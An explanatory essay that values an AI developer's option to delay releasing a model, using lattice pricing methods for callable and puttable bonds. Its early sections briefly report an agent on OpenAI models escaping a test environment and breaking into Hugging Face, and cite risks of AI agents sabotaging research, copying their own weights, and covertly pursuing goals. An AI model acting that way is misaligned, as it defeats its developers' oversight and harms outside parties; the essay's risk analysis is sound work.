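# Valuing an AI developer's option to delay a model release with the lattice methods used for callable bonds

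## The release decision as an option

An artificial intelligence (AI) developer that has trained a new model can release it to everyone, limit access to chosen customers or its own staff, withhold it permanently, or delay the decision while it continues testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the forms of release. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the model on its own machines and users reach it over the internet.

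The decision is hard because the developer does not fully understand what it has built. With more time, it may find a flaw through testing or develop a safeguard, but each month of delay costs it revenue and keeps a useful product from people who would use it.

Economists call this kind of right an option, meaning a right, but not an obligation, to take a stated action at or by a later date. If the right concerns a project or a physical asset, such as the right to open a mine later, they call it a real option. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) treats AI companies' product releases as the exercise of real options. When an option is part of a bond, traders have a standard way to price it. They draw a lattice, a branching diagram of possible future interest rates, and work backwards from its end. Whether that method can also value a developer's right to release a model later depends on what the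 developer is waiting to do and what "worth waiting" means.

### Four points at which a developer can wait

A developer can delay a model at four points: before training, before its own staff use it, before general release, and after release, by withdrawing it. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed delays at three of these points. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it had held back full internal use and general release of other models.

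Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Before the run there are no weights, so nobody can steal or misuse them. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explains why this matters. A developer can end the risks from outside users by taking a model offline, and the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but the weights can still be stolen as long as they exist. Training is therefore the hardest of these steps to reverse. If the developer waits before training, the world is exposed only to the models that already exist and to those that other developers go on to train. But the developer then has no new model to test, so it has to learn from smaller or older models and from forecasts, or else spend the time improving security. Pausing halfway through a run is an intermediate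 option, because the developer can already learn something from the half-trained model, but thieves can already take it.

Once the weights exist, the developer can still delay internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines as making a system available for access or use exclusively for the organisation that developed it. During this delay, the weights could still be stolen and testing could still cause harm. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that an agent running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. The risks of testing complicate any argument for waiting, because developers wait mainly so that they can test.

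Most people who speak of holding a model back mean delaying its general release, but this leaves more at risk than the phrase suggests, because staff may be using the model every day. METR lists the risks of employees misusing the model for ideological or practical reasons, and of AI agents sabotaging research or copying their own weights off the company's hardware. Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. In one, a model that covertly pursues its own goals helps build its successors, and the developer loses control. In the other, a company gathers economic and political power that nobody outside can see. They also expect companies to use some of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in service. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that policymakers and the public lack the information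 to measure such risks.

A company that uses an unreleased model to write code or speed up its research already gets part of the model's value, so delaying the release costs it less than the lost sales. The risks of internal use continue during the delay, and some of them fall on people outside the company.

Withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability, as Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A state agency or an organised criminal group may steal weights, buy access through an intermediary, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, or turn to a foreign release. The many small organisations that maintain and defend software often cannot. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and defenders need about 1.43 years. If the chance of success per unit of time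 is constant, as the model assumes, about 38 percent of these attackers would have a substitute after six months of withholding, compared with about 30 percent of defenders. The rates are illustrative assumptions. Withholding is almost fully effective against casual attackers, who have hardly any other route. Commey does not conclude that release is generally better, and each of the four release policies compared comes out best under some set of assumptions.

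After release, a developer can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall weights that others have copied. Commey's baseline therefore includes a one-time cost for the irreversibility of open-weight release. Switching off a hosted model also doesn't undo the harm that users did with it or remove any copies they trained on its answers.

Companies already plan for stopping at more than one of these points. METR's comparison of twelve developers' safety policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found conditions for halting release in nine and for halting development in eight. OpenAI's policy, for instance, required safeguards before release once a model reached "High" capability, and during development as well once it reached "Critical" capability. If such a condition binds, it obliges the developer to stop, whereas an option would let the developer choose. Anthropic's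 chief executive, Amodei (2026), covers both cases in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* when he writes of developers "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Only the willing ones hold an option in the strict sense. A binding rule removes some of the developer's choices, though it may leave the release date open.

### Calls, puts and a used van

Suppose a seller offers a used van for 9,000 and agrees to keep that price open for a month. The buyer holds a call, a right to buy at a set price. If the seller also promises to buy the van back for 8,000 at any time in the first year, the buyer holds a put as well, a right to sell at a set price. The put is an embedded option because it comes with the sale and nobody trades it separately. Exercising an option means using it, which normally ends it, so a buyer who has bought the van no longer has the call.

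Similar vans sell elsewhere for 9,500 today, so the buyer would save 500 by exercising the call now. This gain from immediate exercise is the call's intrinsic value. If similar vans sold for 8,800, the intrinsic value would be zero, not minus 200, because the buyer doesn't have to exercise the call.

Now suppose that in a month similar vans will sell for either 10,500 or 8,500, with equal chances. If the price rises, the call saves the buyer 1,500. If it falls, the buyer lets the call lapse and buys elsewhere. The average gain from waiting is 750, so, ignoring interest, the call is worth 750 today. This is 250 more than its intrinsic value, and the difference is its time value. The call has time value because the buyer gains if the price rises but doesn't have to use the call if it falls. If the two possible prices were 11,500 and 7,500 instead, their average would be the same, but the call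 would be worth 1,250. The right to decide later is therefore worth more when volatility, the expected size of price movements per unit of time, is higher.

Releasing a model resembles exercising a call option. The developer pays for the launch, accepts the harm that may follow, and receives the value of having the model in use. Withdrawing a hosted model resembles exercising a put, because the developer gives up the model's future income and avoids further losses. Bonds can include either option. A call lets the issuer redeem the bond early, and a put lets the holder sell it back to the issuer early.

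Unlike the van buyer, who exercises the call once, a developer can keep changing a model after launch. Buhai models this with two kinds of upgrade, a cheap and reversible "patch" and a more expensive, less reversible "pivot", such as a new base model. The company tracks a private measure of its technical standing and reputation. It patches when the measure falls to a lower limit, pivots when it rises to an upper one, and does nothing in between, so long gaps between releases can be deliberate. Buhai proposes testing this theory of release timing on release notes and evaluation reports, but the theory alone cannot establish that companies reason this way. It does show why reversibility matters so much, since a developer has little reason to delay a step it can cheaply undo.

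### The value of the right and the advantage of waiting

A right that costs nothing to hold is never worth less than zero, because the holder need not use it, but waiting to use it can still lose money. Suppose the buyer needs a van for work and would have to hire one for 300 during the month. Waiting would then bring 750 less 300, or 450, while buying today brings 500. The call is still worth 500, because the buyer can use it today, but waiting would leave the buyer 50 worse off.

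The advantage of waiting is the value of deciding later minus the value of the better alternative, acting now or never acting. For the buyer it is 450 minus 500, or minus 50. If the hire cost 250, it would be zero. For a model that looks too dangerous to release today, the better alternative is to withhold it permanently, which gains nothing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported such fears at both companies.

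Even the claim that the right to delay is never worth less than zero needs care for a trained model, because the developer has to pay to guard the weights and bear the risk that they are stolen anyway. METR notes that merely storing a powerful model's weights can pose an unacceptable risk of theft. The developer can end the cost of guarding the weights by deleting them, but that does not recover a copy that someone has already stolen.

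A formula in *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) shows how the cost of delay enters. It concerns a firm that may launch a product at any time, with no last date. The launch costs I, and the launched product would be worth V, which moves at random. The firm does best to launch once V reaches a threshold:

threshold = β × I / (β − 1)

The firm should wait to release the model until its value, V, reaches β/(β − 1) times the launch cost. β is a number above 1 that depends on the interest rate, the volatility of V, and the annual return the firm forgoes by waiting. With an interest rate of 4 percent, a volatility of about 28 percent a year and a forgone return of 6 percent, β is about 2, so the firm should wait until the model is worth about twice what the launch costs.

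If launching costs I = 100 and the product is worth V = 150, launching today yields 50. Below the launch threshold, here 200, the right to launch is worth (threshold − I) × (V / threshold)^β. With β = 2, this is 100 × 0.75², or 56.25, so waiting is worth 6.25 more than launching today. This advantage disappears once the product is worth 200 or more, and the firm should then launch. If the forgone return shrinks towards zero, the threshold rises without limit and the firm never launches, because the return lost by waiting is the only reason to launch in this model.

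The same work distinguishes a delay that a firm chooses from one that somebody else imposes. In this model, an imposed delay can never benefit the firm, since it was already free to wait. The size of the loss depends on whether the firm can still hold back when the delay ends. If the product is worth 250, the imposed delay is one year and the other numbers are as before, a firm that must launch at the end of the year, whatever has happened to V, loses about 10.6. A firm that can reconsider and hold back loses less. A review, in which the developer decides again after a period of testing, therefore differs from a postponement. If the launch will go ahead whatever the tests find, the tests add nothing to the value of the delay, though a safeguard built in the meantime still might.

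Expected progress alone does not settle whether a developer should delay a release. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) studies firms that adopt AI rather than those that develop it, and finds that faster expected progress can make AI more valuable to a firm while making immediate full adoption less attractive than waiting. It adds that this is "not an argument for delay in general". A firm that waits gives up the earnings from today's system and what its staff would have learned by running it.

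Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on whose gains and losses are counted, so people who agree on the facts about a model can still disagree on whether its developer should wait. Commey describes a private laboratory that maximises its profit minus the share of the harm it bears, while a social planner counts all of the harm. Suppose a delay costs the laboratory 10 in profit and prevents an expected harm of 30, of which the laboratory would have borne a fifth. The laboratory avoids 6 in expected harm but loses 10 in profit, so the delay leaves it 4 worse off. If all the harm is counted, and users' losses from the wait are left out, the delay is worth 20.

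The question is therefore when the advantage of waiting is positive, and for whom. The evidence comes from formal models, experiments and field data on how people use options, what AI developers have done, and measurements of how fast AI capabilities change.

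## How a lattice prices callable and puttable bonds

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The borrower, called the issuer, usually pays a fixed amount of interest each year, called the coupon, and repays the face value at the end. When the payments are certain, an investor can value the bond by discounting, which means dividing each payment by what 1 invested today would grow to by the payment date. At 5 percent a year, 105 due in one year is worth 105/1.05, or 100, today.

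An embedded option makes a bond's payments uncertain. The issuer of a callable bond gains by redeeming it early when interest rates have fallen, because it can borrow the same sum at a lower rate. The holder of a puttable bond gains by selling it back early when rates have risen, because the money will earn more elsewhere. Each has to decide whether to exercise the option now or wait.

Discounting the promised payments ignores this decision. *Valuation of Bonds with Embedded Options and Option-Adjusted Measures*, a set of lecture notes, points out that the holder of a callable bond may never receive the last promised payment, because the issuer may refinance first. Investors sometimes calculate the bond's yield to each possible call date and rely on the lowest, the "yield to worst". This convention is cautious, but it ignores volatility and treats the call date as known. The date depends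 on future interest rates, which also determine how heavily to discount the payments.

*Using the Lattice Model to Value Bonds with Embedded Options*, by Fabozzi, Kalotay and Dorigan, starts from the principle that a financial instrument is worth the present value of its expected cash flow. To calculate a callable bond's expected cash flow, an analyst must first set out how interest rates might move and what the issuer would do in each case.

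### From forecasts to fitted lattices

Economists valued callable bonds before they had lattices fitted to market prices. In *A Heterogeneous-Expectations Model of the Value of Bonds Bearing Call Options*, Bodie and Friedman (1977) worked out the issuer's best refinancing strategy and the resulting value of the bond, allowing people's expectations to differ. Other early models began with an equation for how interest rates move and derived bond prices from it. Kim, Stoyanov and colleagues (2018) explain that many bonds appeared mispriced because their actual prices did not match these models exactly.

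Ho and Lee (1986) reversed the procedure by taking the prices of existing bonds as given and fitting a branching model to them. The model allowed no arbitrage, meaning no riskless profit from buying some bonds and selling others.

In the same year, Goldman Sachs was trying to understand losses on its bond trades. Interest rates had fallen, and households and companies had used their embedded options to refinance their debts. In response, Fischer Black, Emanuel Derman and William Toy built a lattice, which Goldman Sachs says it used for several years before publication to price options for clients and hedge its own positions. Their paper, *A One-Factor Model of Interest Rates* (1990), describes a lattice fitted to current long-term rates and to estimates of their volatility.

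Kalotay, Williams and Fabozzi (1993) then presented a simpler lattice for bonds with embedded options. In *Term-Structure Models Using Binomial Trees*, Buetow and Sochacki compare the three models. Ho and Lee's model assumes the same volatility for all rates and can produce negative interest rates. The Kalotay model avoids negative rates because each move multiplies the rate instead of adding to it. The model of Black and his co-authors also lets volatility differ from one date to another. The method is still a standard part of investment analysts' training. CFA Institute's *Valuation and Analysis of Bonds with Embedded Options*, part of its 2026 curriculum, teaches candidates to generate the lattice, decide at each point whether the holder would exercise the option, and discount backwards to the present.

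### Fitting the lattice to bond prices

An example bond matures in three years and has a face value of 100 and an annual coupon of 5. The one-year interest rate is 5 percent now. It will be 6 or 4 percent in a year, and 7.2, 4.8 or 3.2 percent in two years.

```
Now        After one year     After two years

                                   7.2%
                6%
5%                                 4.8%
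                4%
                                   3.2%
```

Each rate in the diagram belongs to a node, which represents one state at one date. The rate can move up or down from each node, and the calculation gives the two moves equal weight. A rise followed by a fall leads to the same 4.8 percent as a fall followed by a rise. Pedersen, Shiu and Thorlacius (1989) explain in *Arbitrage-Free Pricing of Interest-Rate Contingent Claims* that this keeps the lattice small. After thirty steps, there are only 31 nodes at that date. If the paths never met, the number of nodes would double at each step and exceed a billion by the thirtieth.

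An analyst calibrates the future rates in the lattice, choosing them so that the lattice reproduces market prices. They are not forecasts. The most convenient prices to use are those of zero-coupon bonds, which make a single payment, their face value, at maturity. Suppose a one-year zero-coupon bond with a face value of 100 sells for 95.24. Since 100/95.24 is 1.05, today's one-year rate is 5 percent.

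Now suppose a two-year zero-coupon bond sells for 90.71. In a year it will have one year left, and its price will depend on the one-year rate at that time. The analyst has to find two possible rates from a single price, so some further assumption is needed. The usual one is a fixed ratio between adjacent rates, here 1.5. If the lower rate is r, the upper rate is 1.5r, and r has to satisfy

90.71 = ½ × [100/(1 + r) + 100/(1 + 1.5r)] / 1.05

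The analyst can find the lower rate by trial. A rate of 3 percent gives a price of 91.80, which is too high, and 5 percent gives 89.65, which is too low. A rate of 4 percent gives the correct price of 90.71, so the rates at the two nodes are 4 percent and 6 percent.

The next date works the same way. The three possible rates are r, 1.5r and 2.25r, and a three-year zero-coupon bond price of 86.42 implies rates of 3.2, 4.8 and 7.2 percent. Ritchken's *Option Models for Bonds and Interest Rate Claims* shortens the work with state prices. A state price is what an investor would pay today to receive 1 only if the rate reaches a particular node. The state prices for the nodes after two years are 0.2246, 0.4536 and 0.2289, from the highest rate to the lowest. They sum to 0.9071, today's price of a certain 1 in two years. With these prices, the analyst can find the third year's rates from one equation,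 without going back through the earlier dates.

The ratio of 1.5 expresses the volatility of the interest rate. Lyuu (2005) gives the formula, in which Δt is the length of a step in years:

volatility = ½ × ln(upper rate / lower rate) / √Δt

For a ratio of 1.5 and steps of one year, this is about 20 percent a year. The figure is a proportion of the rate itself, so a rate of 5 percent typically moves by about one percentage point in a year.

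An analyst who skipped the calibration and picked plausible future rates could easily create an arbitrage opportunity. In Ritchken's example, bonds of every maturity yield 10 percent today and will all yield either 12 percent or 8 percent in a year. A trader could then sell two-year bonds with a face value of 1,000 and spend the proceeds on one-year bonds with a face value of about 453 and three-year bonds with a face value of about 552. The trade costs nothing and earns about 0.18 whichever way rates move. Since the trader could repeat it without limit, no real market could work like this for long.

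### Working backwards from the last date

Once the lattice fits, the analyst values the bond by backward induction, starting at the last date and working towards the present. Each value below is the value just after the issuer pays that date's coupon.

After two years only one payment of 105 remains. If the one-year rate is then 7.2 percent, the bond is worth 105/1.072, or 97.95. At 4.8 percent it is worth 100.19, and at 3.2 percent it is worth 101.74.

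One year earlier, the bond's value is the average of the two values that can follow, plus the coupon due in the meantime, discounted at that node's rate. At the 6 percent node this is

(½ × 97.95 + ½ × 100.19 + 5) / 1.06 = 98.18

and at the 4 percent node it is

(½ × 100.19 + ½ × 101.74 + 5) / 1.04 = 101.89

The same step at 5 percent gives today's value, (½ × 98.18 + ½ × 101.89 + 5)/1.05 = 100.03. An investor could get the same figure without a lattice by valuing the three payments at the prices of the three zero-coupon bonds, because the analyst fitted the lattice to those prices.

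If the issuer can call the bond at 100 after one year or after two, the analyst compares the call price with the continuation value at each node on those dates. The continuation value is what the bond is worth if it stays outstanding until the next date. The issuer wants to owe as little as possible, so the callable bond is worth the lower of the two values.

After two years, the issuer does not call the bond at the 7.2 percent node, where it is worth 97.95, but calls it at the other two nodes, where it would otherwise be worth more than 100. After one year, the continuation value at the 6 percent node is (½ × 97.95 + ½ × 100 + 5)/1.06, or 98.09, so the issuer waits. At the 4 percent node it is 105/1.04, or 100.96, so the issuer calls and the holder receives 100. Today's value is (½ × 98.09 + ½ × 100 + 5)/1.05, or 99.09. The plain bond is worth 100.03, so the call is worth 0.94 to the issuer,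 and the holder pays that much less for the bond.

If the holder has a put on the same terms, the holder chooses the higher of the bond's continuation value and the put price at each node. After two years, the holder sells the bond back only at the 7.2 percent node. At the 6 percent node a year earlier, the continuation value is (½ × 100 + ½ × 100.19 + 5)/1.06, or 99.15, so the holder sells the bond back for 100. At the 4 percent node, the holder keeps the bond, which is worth 101.89. The puttable bond is worth 100.90 today, and the put is worth 0.87.

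| Date and one-year rate | Plain bond | Callable at 100 | Puttable at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, 5% | 100.03 | 99.09 | 100.90 |
| After one year, 6% | 98.18 | 98.09 | 100 (put) |
| After one year, 4% | 101.89 | 100 (called) | 101.89 |
| After two years, 7.2% | 97.95 | 97.95 | 100 (put) |
| After two years, 4.8% | 100.19 | 100 (called) | 100.19 |
| After two years, 3.2% | 101.74 | 100 (called) | 101.74 |

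The analyst can also value the call by itself to show the advantage of waiting at each node. At the 4 percent node, calling at once lets the issuer cancel a debt worth 101.89 for 100, a gain of 1.89. If it waits, it will gain either 0.19 or 1.74 a year later, which average 0.93 after discounting at 4 percent. The advantage of waiting is 0.93 minus 1.89, or minus 0.96, because the issuer would pay another year's coupon of 5 on money it could now borrow at 4 percent. At the 6 percent node, calling at once would lose 1.82 and never calling would gain nothing. The issuer waits, because the rate may still fall to 4.8 percent, which makes waiting worth 0.09.

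If the call price were 102 instead of 100, the call would be worthless in this lattice. The plain bond is worth at most 101.89 at any node where the issuer could call it, so the issuer would never pay 102 to redeem it. The callable bond would therefore be worth 100.03, the same as the plain bond.

Real call prices often change over a bond's life. In *More on Callable Bonds*, Carpenter describes a typical ten-year bond that the issuer cannot call for the first five years and can then call at a price that falls gradually towards the face value. A falling price gives the issuer another reason to wait, but waiting is not always worth more than calling. Carpenter works through a two-year bond with an 8 percent coupon that the issuer can call at 102 after a year or at 101 six months later. At the middle node after one year, calling at 102 gains the issuer 0.42, while waiting for the lower price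 is worth 0.26, so the issuer calls immediately.

A bond can also include both options, but their separate values then no longer add up to the right price. Ritchken asks whether such a bond is worth the plain bond minus the call plus the put. For the three-year bond, that sum is 99.96. But if both parties can act at 100 after one year, the holder will sell the bond back if the rate is 6 percent, and the issuer will call it if the rate is 4 percent. Either way the bond pays 105 in a year, so it is worth exactly 100 today. The 0.04 difference comes from the issuer's chance to call in the second year if rates rise in the first. That chance has some value when only the issuer has an option, but here the holder has already sold the bond back by then.

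### What volatility does to each option

To see the effect of volatility, the analyst must change the ratio between adjacent rates and recalibrate so that the plain bond keeps its price of 100.03. Without volatility, the zero-coupon prices imply one-year rates of 4.99 percent next year and 4.97 percent the year after. The call is then worth 0.03 and the put is worth nothing. An investor who valued the callable bond along this single path would miss almost all of the call's value of 0.94 at 20 percent volatility.

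Doubling the volatility to about 41 percent raises the call to 1.87 and the put to 1.69. The callable bond falls to 98.17 and the puttable bond rises to 101.73. Both options gain value for the same reason as the van buyer's call. When rates fall a long way, the issuer cancels a more valuable debt for the same 100, and when they rise a long way, it keeps the bond outstanding. The issuer's option gains value at the holder's expense, so higher volatility lowers what the holder will pay for a callable bond.

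At the doubled volatility, the plain bond would be worth 103.62 if rates fell in the first year, so a call at 102, worthless at the original volatility, would have some value.

### Why the result is a price

The call's value of 0.94 does not depend on anyone's forecast of interest rates, because a trader can replicate the call with bonds that already trade, and the call must cost the same as that combination of bonds.

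In a year the call will be worth 1.89 if the rate falls to 4 percent and 0.09 if it rises to 6 percent. To copy it, the trader buys two-year zero-coupon bonds with a face value of 99.32 and sells one-year zero-coupon bonds with a face value of 93.60, which amounts to borrowing for a year. The purchase costs 90.09 and the sale brings in 89.15, so the copy costs 0.94. If the rate falls, the two-year bonds will be worth 95.50, and the trader will have about 1.89 after repaying the 93.60. If it rises, they will be worth 93.69, which leaves 0.09, enough to set up a new copy for the second year. The trader has to use bonds because, as Dybvig (2000) notes, the interest rate itself is not an asset anyone can hold.

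If someone offered 1.20 for the call, the trader could sell it, build the copy for 0.94 and keep the 0.26 difference without risk. Two people who accept the same lattice should therefore agree on the call's price, even if one is sure that rates will rise and the other is sure that they will fall.

This is also why the equal odds in the lattice are risk-neutral probabilities, the odds at which discounted average payoffs equal market prices, and not a forecast. Pedersen and colleagues stress that they need not be the real probabilities. If they were, all bonds would have the same expected return over the next period, but investors usually demand extra return for holding riskier bonds.

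Carpenter's *No Arbitrage Pricing of Derivatives* derives a risk-neutral probability from market prices. In its example, a call gives the right to buy a zero-coupon bond for 975 in six months, when the bond will be worth either 972.29 or 976.09. The call will therefore pay either nothing or about 1.09. A portfolio of two zero-coupon bonds with the same payoffs costs about 0.45 today. With equal odds, the discounted average payoff would be 0.53, so the market prices imply a risk-neutral probability of only about 42 percent that the call pays. In the three-year example, the analyst instead fixed the odds at one half and found the rates that fitted the prices. Ritchken notes that one could also fix the rates and adjust the odds, so different lattices can fit the same bond prices.

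The argument holds only in a market close to the ideal one that Pedersen and colleagues describe, which has no taxes, trading costs or limits on selling borrowed bonds, and where everybody receives information at the same time. It also takes the possible future rates as given. Carpenter warns that the option price is only as accurate as the future payoffs the analyst assumed.

Choosing the ratio of 1.5 requires some judgement, because the prices of zero-coupon bonds do not determine it. Carpenter's *Bond Option Models* estimates the volatility from past interest rates, so anyone who disputes the estimate can dispute the value of the call. An analyst can instead solve for the volatility that reproduces the price of an option already on the market, so that the lattice reflects how the market prices uncertainty.

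### Where the method goes wrong for bonds

The lattice in the example has a single source of uncertainty, the one-year rate, and every bond price depends on it. Carpenter points out that in such a model all bond prices rise and fall together, so long-term yields can never rise while short-term yields fall. Actual yields sometimes do move in opposite directions. A model with a second source of uncertainty allows for this, but each node then leads to four others instead of two, and the analyst has more to calibrate.

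A model that fits some prices exactly can still misprice other securities. Backus, Foresi and Zin (1996), in *Arbitrage Opportunities in Arbitrage-Free Models of Bond Pricing*, tested this in an artificial economy where they knew how interest rates behaved. Rates tended to return to their average, so a fall in the short-term rate faded with time and raised the prices of long-term bonds only moderately. They then applied a version of the Black, Derman and Toy model, which has no such tendency, and fitted it to current bond yields and to options on short-term bonds. The model reproduced those prices exactly but overpriced six-month options on bonds of two years or longer by more than 150 percent. In this setting, an analyst using the model would overstate the value of the call to the issuer and undervalue long-term callable bonds. Backus, Foresi and Zin acknowledge that the experiment cannot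 establish how large such errors are in real markets.

Backus and colleagues also describe an inconsistency in how traders use these models. A trader who values an option with a lattice assumes that the volatilities in it are known and fixed, but recalibrates it when prices move. They quote Black and Karasinski, who wrote that "a minute later, we start using a new volatility". Recalibration keeps the model close to current prices, but the need for it is evidence that the assumed process is wrong.

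The weakness matters most when investors use a lattice to decide which bonds are cheap. Suppose the callable bond sells for 98.50, but the lattice values it at 99.09. Adding 0.35 percentage points to every rate in the lattice lowers that value to 98.50. This addition is the option-adjusted spread, which investors read as the bond's extra return after allowing for the call. Part of it may compensate for the risk that the issuer will default or that the bond will be hard to sell. But with the doubled volatility, the lattice would have valued the bond at 98.17, below the market price, so the spread would have been negative and the bond would have looked expensive instead of cheap.

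Babbel and Zenios (1992), in *Pitfalls in the Analysis of Option-Adjusted Spreads*, found this problem in securities backed by American home loans, which borrowers can repay early. They calculated the spreads with three lattices, all fitted to the same current interest rates. One had a constant volatility of 10 percent, another a constant 14 percent, and the third a volatility that fell from 20 to 9 percent over thirty years. The choice of lattice changed both the spreads and which securities looked most attractive.

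They then compared two models of how quickly homeowners repay. Securities with a 12 percent coupon looked slightly better than those with an 11 percent coupon under one model and significantly worse under the other. Homeowners' contracts let them repay early but don't determine when they will, so the analyst has to predict their behaviour as well as interest rates. The bond example avoids this problem by assuming that the issuer always calls when calling is cheaper, although real issuers may not.

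Babbel and Zenios also report that analysts almost always used a lower volatility for corporate bonds than the one that fitted government bond prices, often without disclosing it. The lower volatility made corporate bonds look more attractive. When the same volatility was used for both, even highly rated corporate bonds often had negative spreads. Babbel and Zenios still regard the spread as a powerful tool for comparing securities, and expect rankings to be more reliable than the spreads themselves when the analyst uses one model throughout.

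### Six conditions behind the method

The calculation for the three-year bond relies on six conditions. A decision outside finance, such as when to release an AI model, may meet only some of them.

1. **An observed state.** On each date the issuer can look up the one-year interest rate, so it knows which node it has reached and whether to call.
2. **Traded prices to fit.** The prices of zero-coupon bonds determine the rates in the lattice, and the same bonds supply the material for copying the option. Without them, an analyst could still work backwards through a lattice, but would have to supply the probabilities and the allowance for risk.
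3. **A process that the option's holder does not influence.** One issuer's decision to call a bond leaves market interest rates practically unchanged. If calling moved the rate, the analyst could not draw the lattice first and work out the decisions afterwards.
4. **Moves of roughly known size.** The analyst can estimate volatility from past rates or infer it from option prices. The rate may rise to 6 percent or fall to 4 percent in a year, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that it jumps to 30.
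5. **Payoffs set by contract.** The coupon, the face value, the call price and the dates are all in writing, so both parties can work out what each action pays at every node.
6. **A fixed life.** The bond ends after three years with a payment of 105, which gives backward induction a known value to start from.

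## Building the same lattice for a model release

A developer can value a release by the same backward induction used for a callable bond. Most parts of the bond have an obvious counterpart in a release, but the interest rate and its volatility do not, and it is easy to pick the wrong counterparts for them.

| Bond | Model release |
|---|---|
| The issuer's right to call | The developer's right to release |
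| The holder's right to put | The developer's right to withdraw a released model |
| The extra coupon an issuer pays by waiting | Revenue and use lost while waiting |
| The one-year interest rate | The developer's belief that the model is flawed |
| Volatility of the rate | How much a review will reveal |
| Payments fixed by contract | The developer's estimates of gain and harm |

### Calls, puts and stages of training

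Trigeorgis, in *Real Options*, describes an oil company with a one-year lease on undeveloped land. The company can start building at any time during the year or let the lease lapse. Trigeorgis treats the right to build as an American call, which the holder can exercise at any time up to the last date. The underlying asset is the value of the finished project, and the exercise price is the cost of building it. If the oil price later collapses, the company can close the plant for good and sell the equipment, which is an American put.

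Release and withdrawal fit this pattern, except that a withdrawn model has no resale value. The put's exercise price is therefore about zero, and exercising the put makes sense only when the model would do more harm than good from then on.

Training adds options before the release. Trigeorgis notes that when a company builds in stages, each payment buys an option on the next stage. Aswath Damodaran's lecture slides on real options give the example of a drug company. Its first trial has a 30 percent chance of failing, at a loss of 50, and a 70 percent chance of leading to a second stage worth 93.37. The right to begin is therefore worth 50.36, even though the drug still has a good chance of failing in the second stage.

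The same arithmetic applies to a half-trained model. Suppose finishing it would cost 60, and the finished model will be worth either 80 or 20, with equal chances. A developer that had to commit today would expect to lose 10. But if a test of the half-trained model will reveal its final value, the developer can finish it only if that value is 80. This gains 20 half of the time, for an expected gain of 10. With the right to stop, it was therefore worth spending up to 10 on the first half of the run.

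### What the developer loses by waiting

Someone who holds a call on a share that pays no dividends has no reason to exercise it early, because waiting preserves both the choice and the interest on the exercise price. Dividends change this because the holder doesn't receive them until they exercise the call and own the share. If the dividends are large enough, exercising early to collect them is better than waiting.

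Revenue lost during a delay works the same way. Damodaran suggests that a patent with n years left loses about 1/n of its value for each year the owner waits, since each year of delay means one less year of sales. In his example, the patent on Avonex, a multiple sclerosis drug, had 17 years to run, so the cost of delay was about 5.9 percent a year. Launching at once would have brought in 3,422 million dollars for an outlay of 2,875 million, a gain of 547 million. Valued as an option, the patent was worth 907 million, because the drug's value was uncertain enough and the cost of delay low enough to make the right to wait valuable. Even so, Damodaran notes that holders usually exercise real options early, which is one reason practitioners prefer a lattice to formulas that assume the holder waits until the last date.

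AI models become outdated faster than drugs. The example below assumes that a one-quarter delay reduces the value by 8 percent, which by Damodaran's rule fits a product with about three years of sales left. A rival's release could make the loss much larger.

### The state is a belief

*Investment in Information in Petroleum, Real Options and Revelation* (Dias, 2002) presents a real option model in which oil prices change over time, but estimates of how much oil a field holds change only when the company obtains information, such as by drilling a well. In one example, a field holds 100, 200, 300 or 400 million barrels, and the company expects 250 million. One more well will raise that expectation to 300 million if it strikes oil and lower it to 200 million if it is dry, with equal chances.

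Whether a finished model has a dangerous flaw is a question of the second kind. The model stays the same, but test results can change the developer's belief about it. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a flaw, and a review catches half of all flaws and never raises a false alarm. The model then has a 5 percent chance of failing the review, which would show that it is flawed. If it passes, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 percent.

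These two possible beliefs average 10 percent, the belief the developer started with. Dias proves that this always holds. A developer that expects testing to lower its estimate on average should already be using the lower figure.

Dias also shows how to measure how much a test can reveal. The variance of the possible new estimates equals the variance that the test is expected to remove. In the oil field, one well removes 2,500 of the original variance of 7,500. For the model, the original variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The review that catches half of all flaws removes about 0.043 of this, a perfect test removes all of it, and a test unrelated to the flaw removes none.

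The variance a test removes plays the role that volatility plays in the bond lattice. The developer's overall uncertainty can't play that role, because waiting has value only if the developer's belief can change before the decision. A developer that understands its model poorly and has no useful test will be just as unsure in three months, so its uncertainty doesn't make waiting more valuable.

Martzoukos and Trigeorgis, in *Resolving a Real Options Paradox with Incomplete Information*, discuss a puzzle that comes from the same confusion. Uncertainty usually makes an option more valuable, and learning reduces uncertainty, so it seems odd that an option holder would want to learn. They answer that learning before investing lets a company act on what it finds, whereas a company that invests without learning still finds out the truth, but only afterwards, from its profits or losses.

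The belief stays constant between tests only if the system does too. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings that reviewers had scored. The agent's reliability changed even between the company's logged updates. The paper estimates, imprecisely, that after about five weeks, uncertainty about the agent's current reliability had grown as large as the biggest change seen at any update. A three-month review of a system that keeps changing could therefore be partly out of date before it ends. The scores could also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined, an improving agent appeared to have stopped improving.

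### The release example

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model. A developer believes its finished model has a 0.1 chance of being flawed. Releasing the model gains 100 if it is sound and loses 500 if it is flawed. Each quarter of delay reduces the value by 8 percent.

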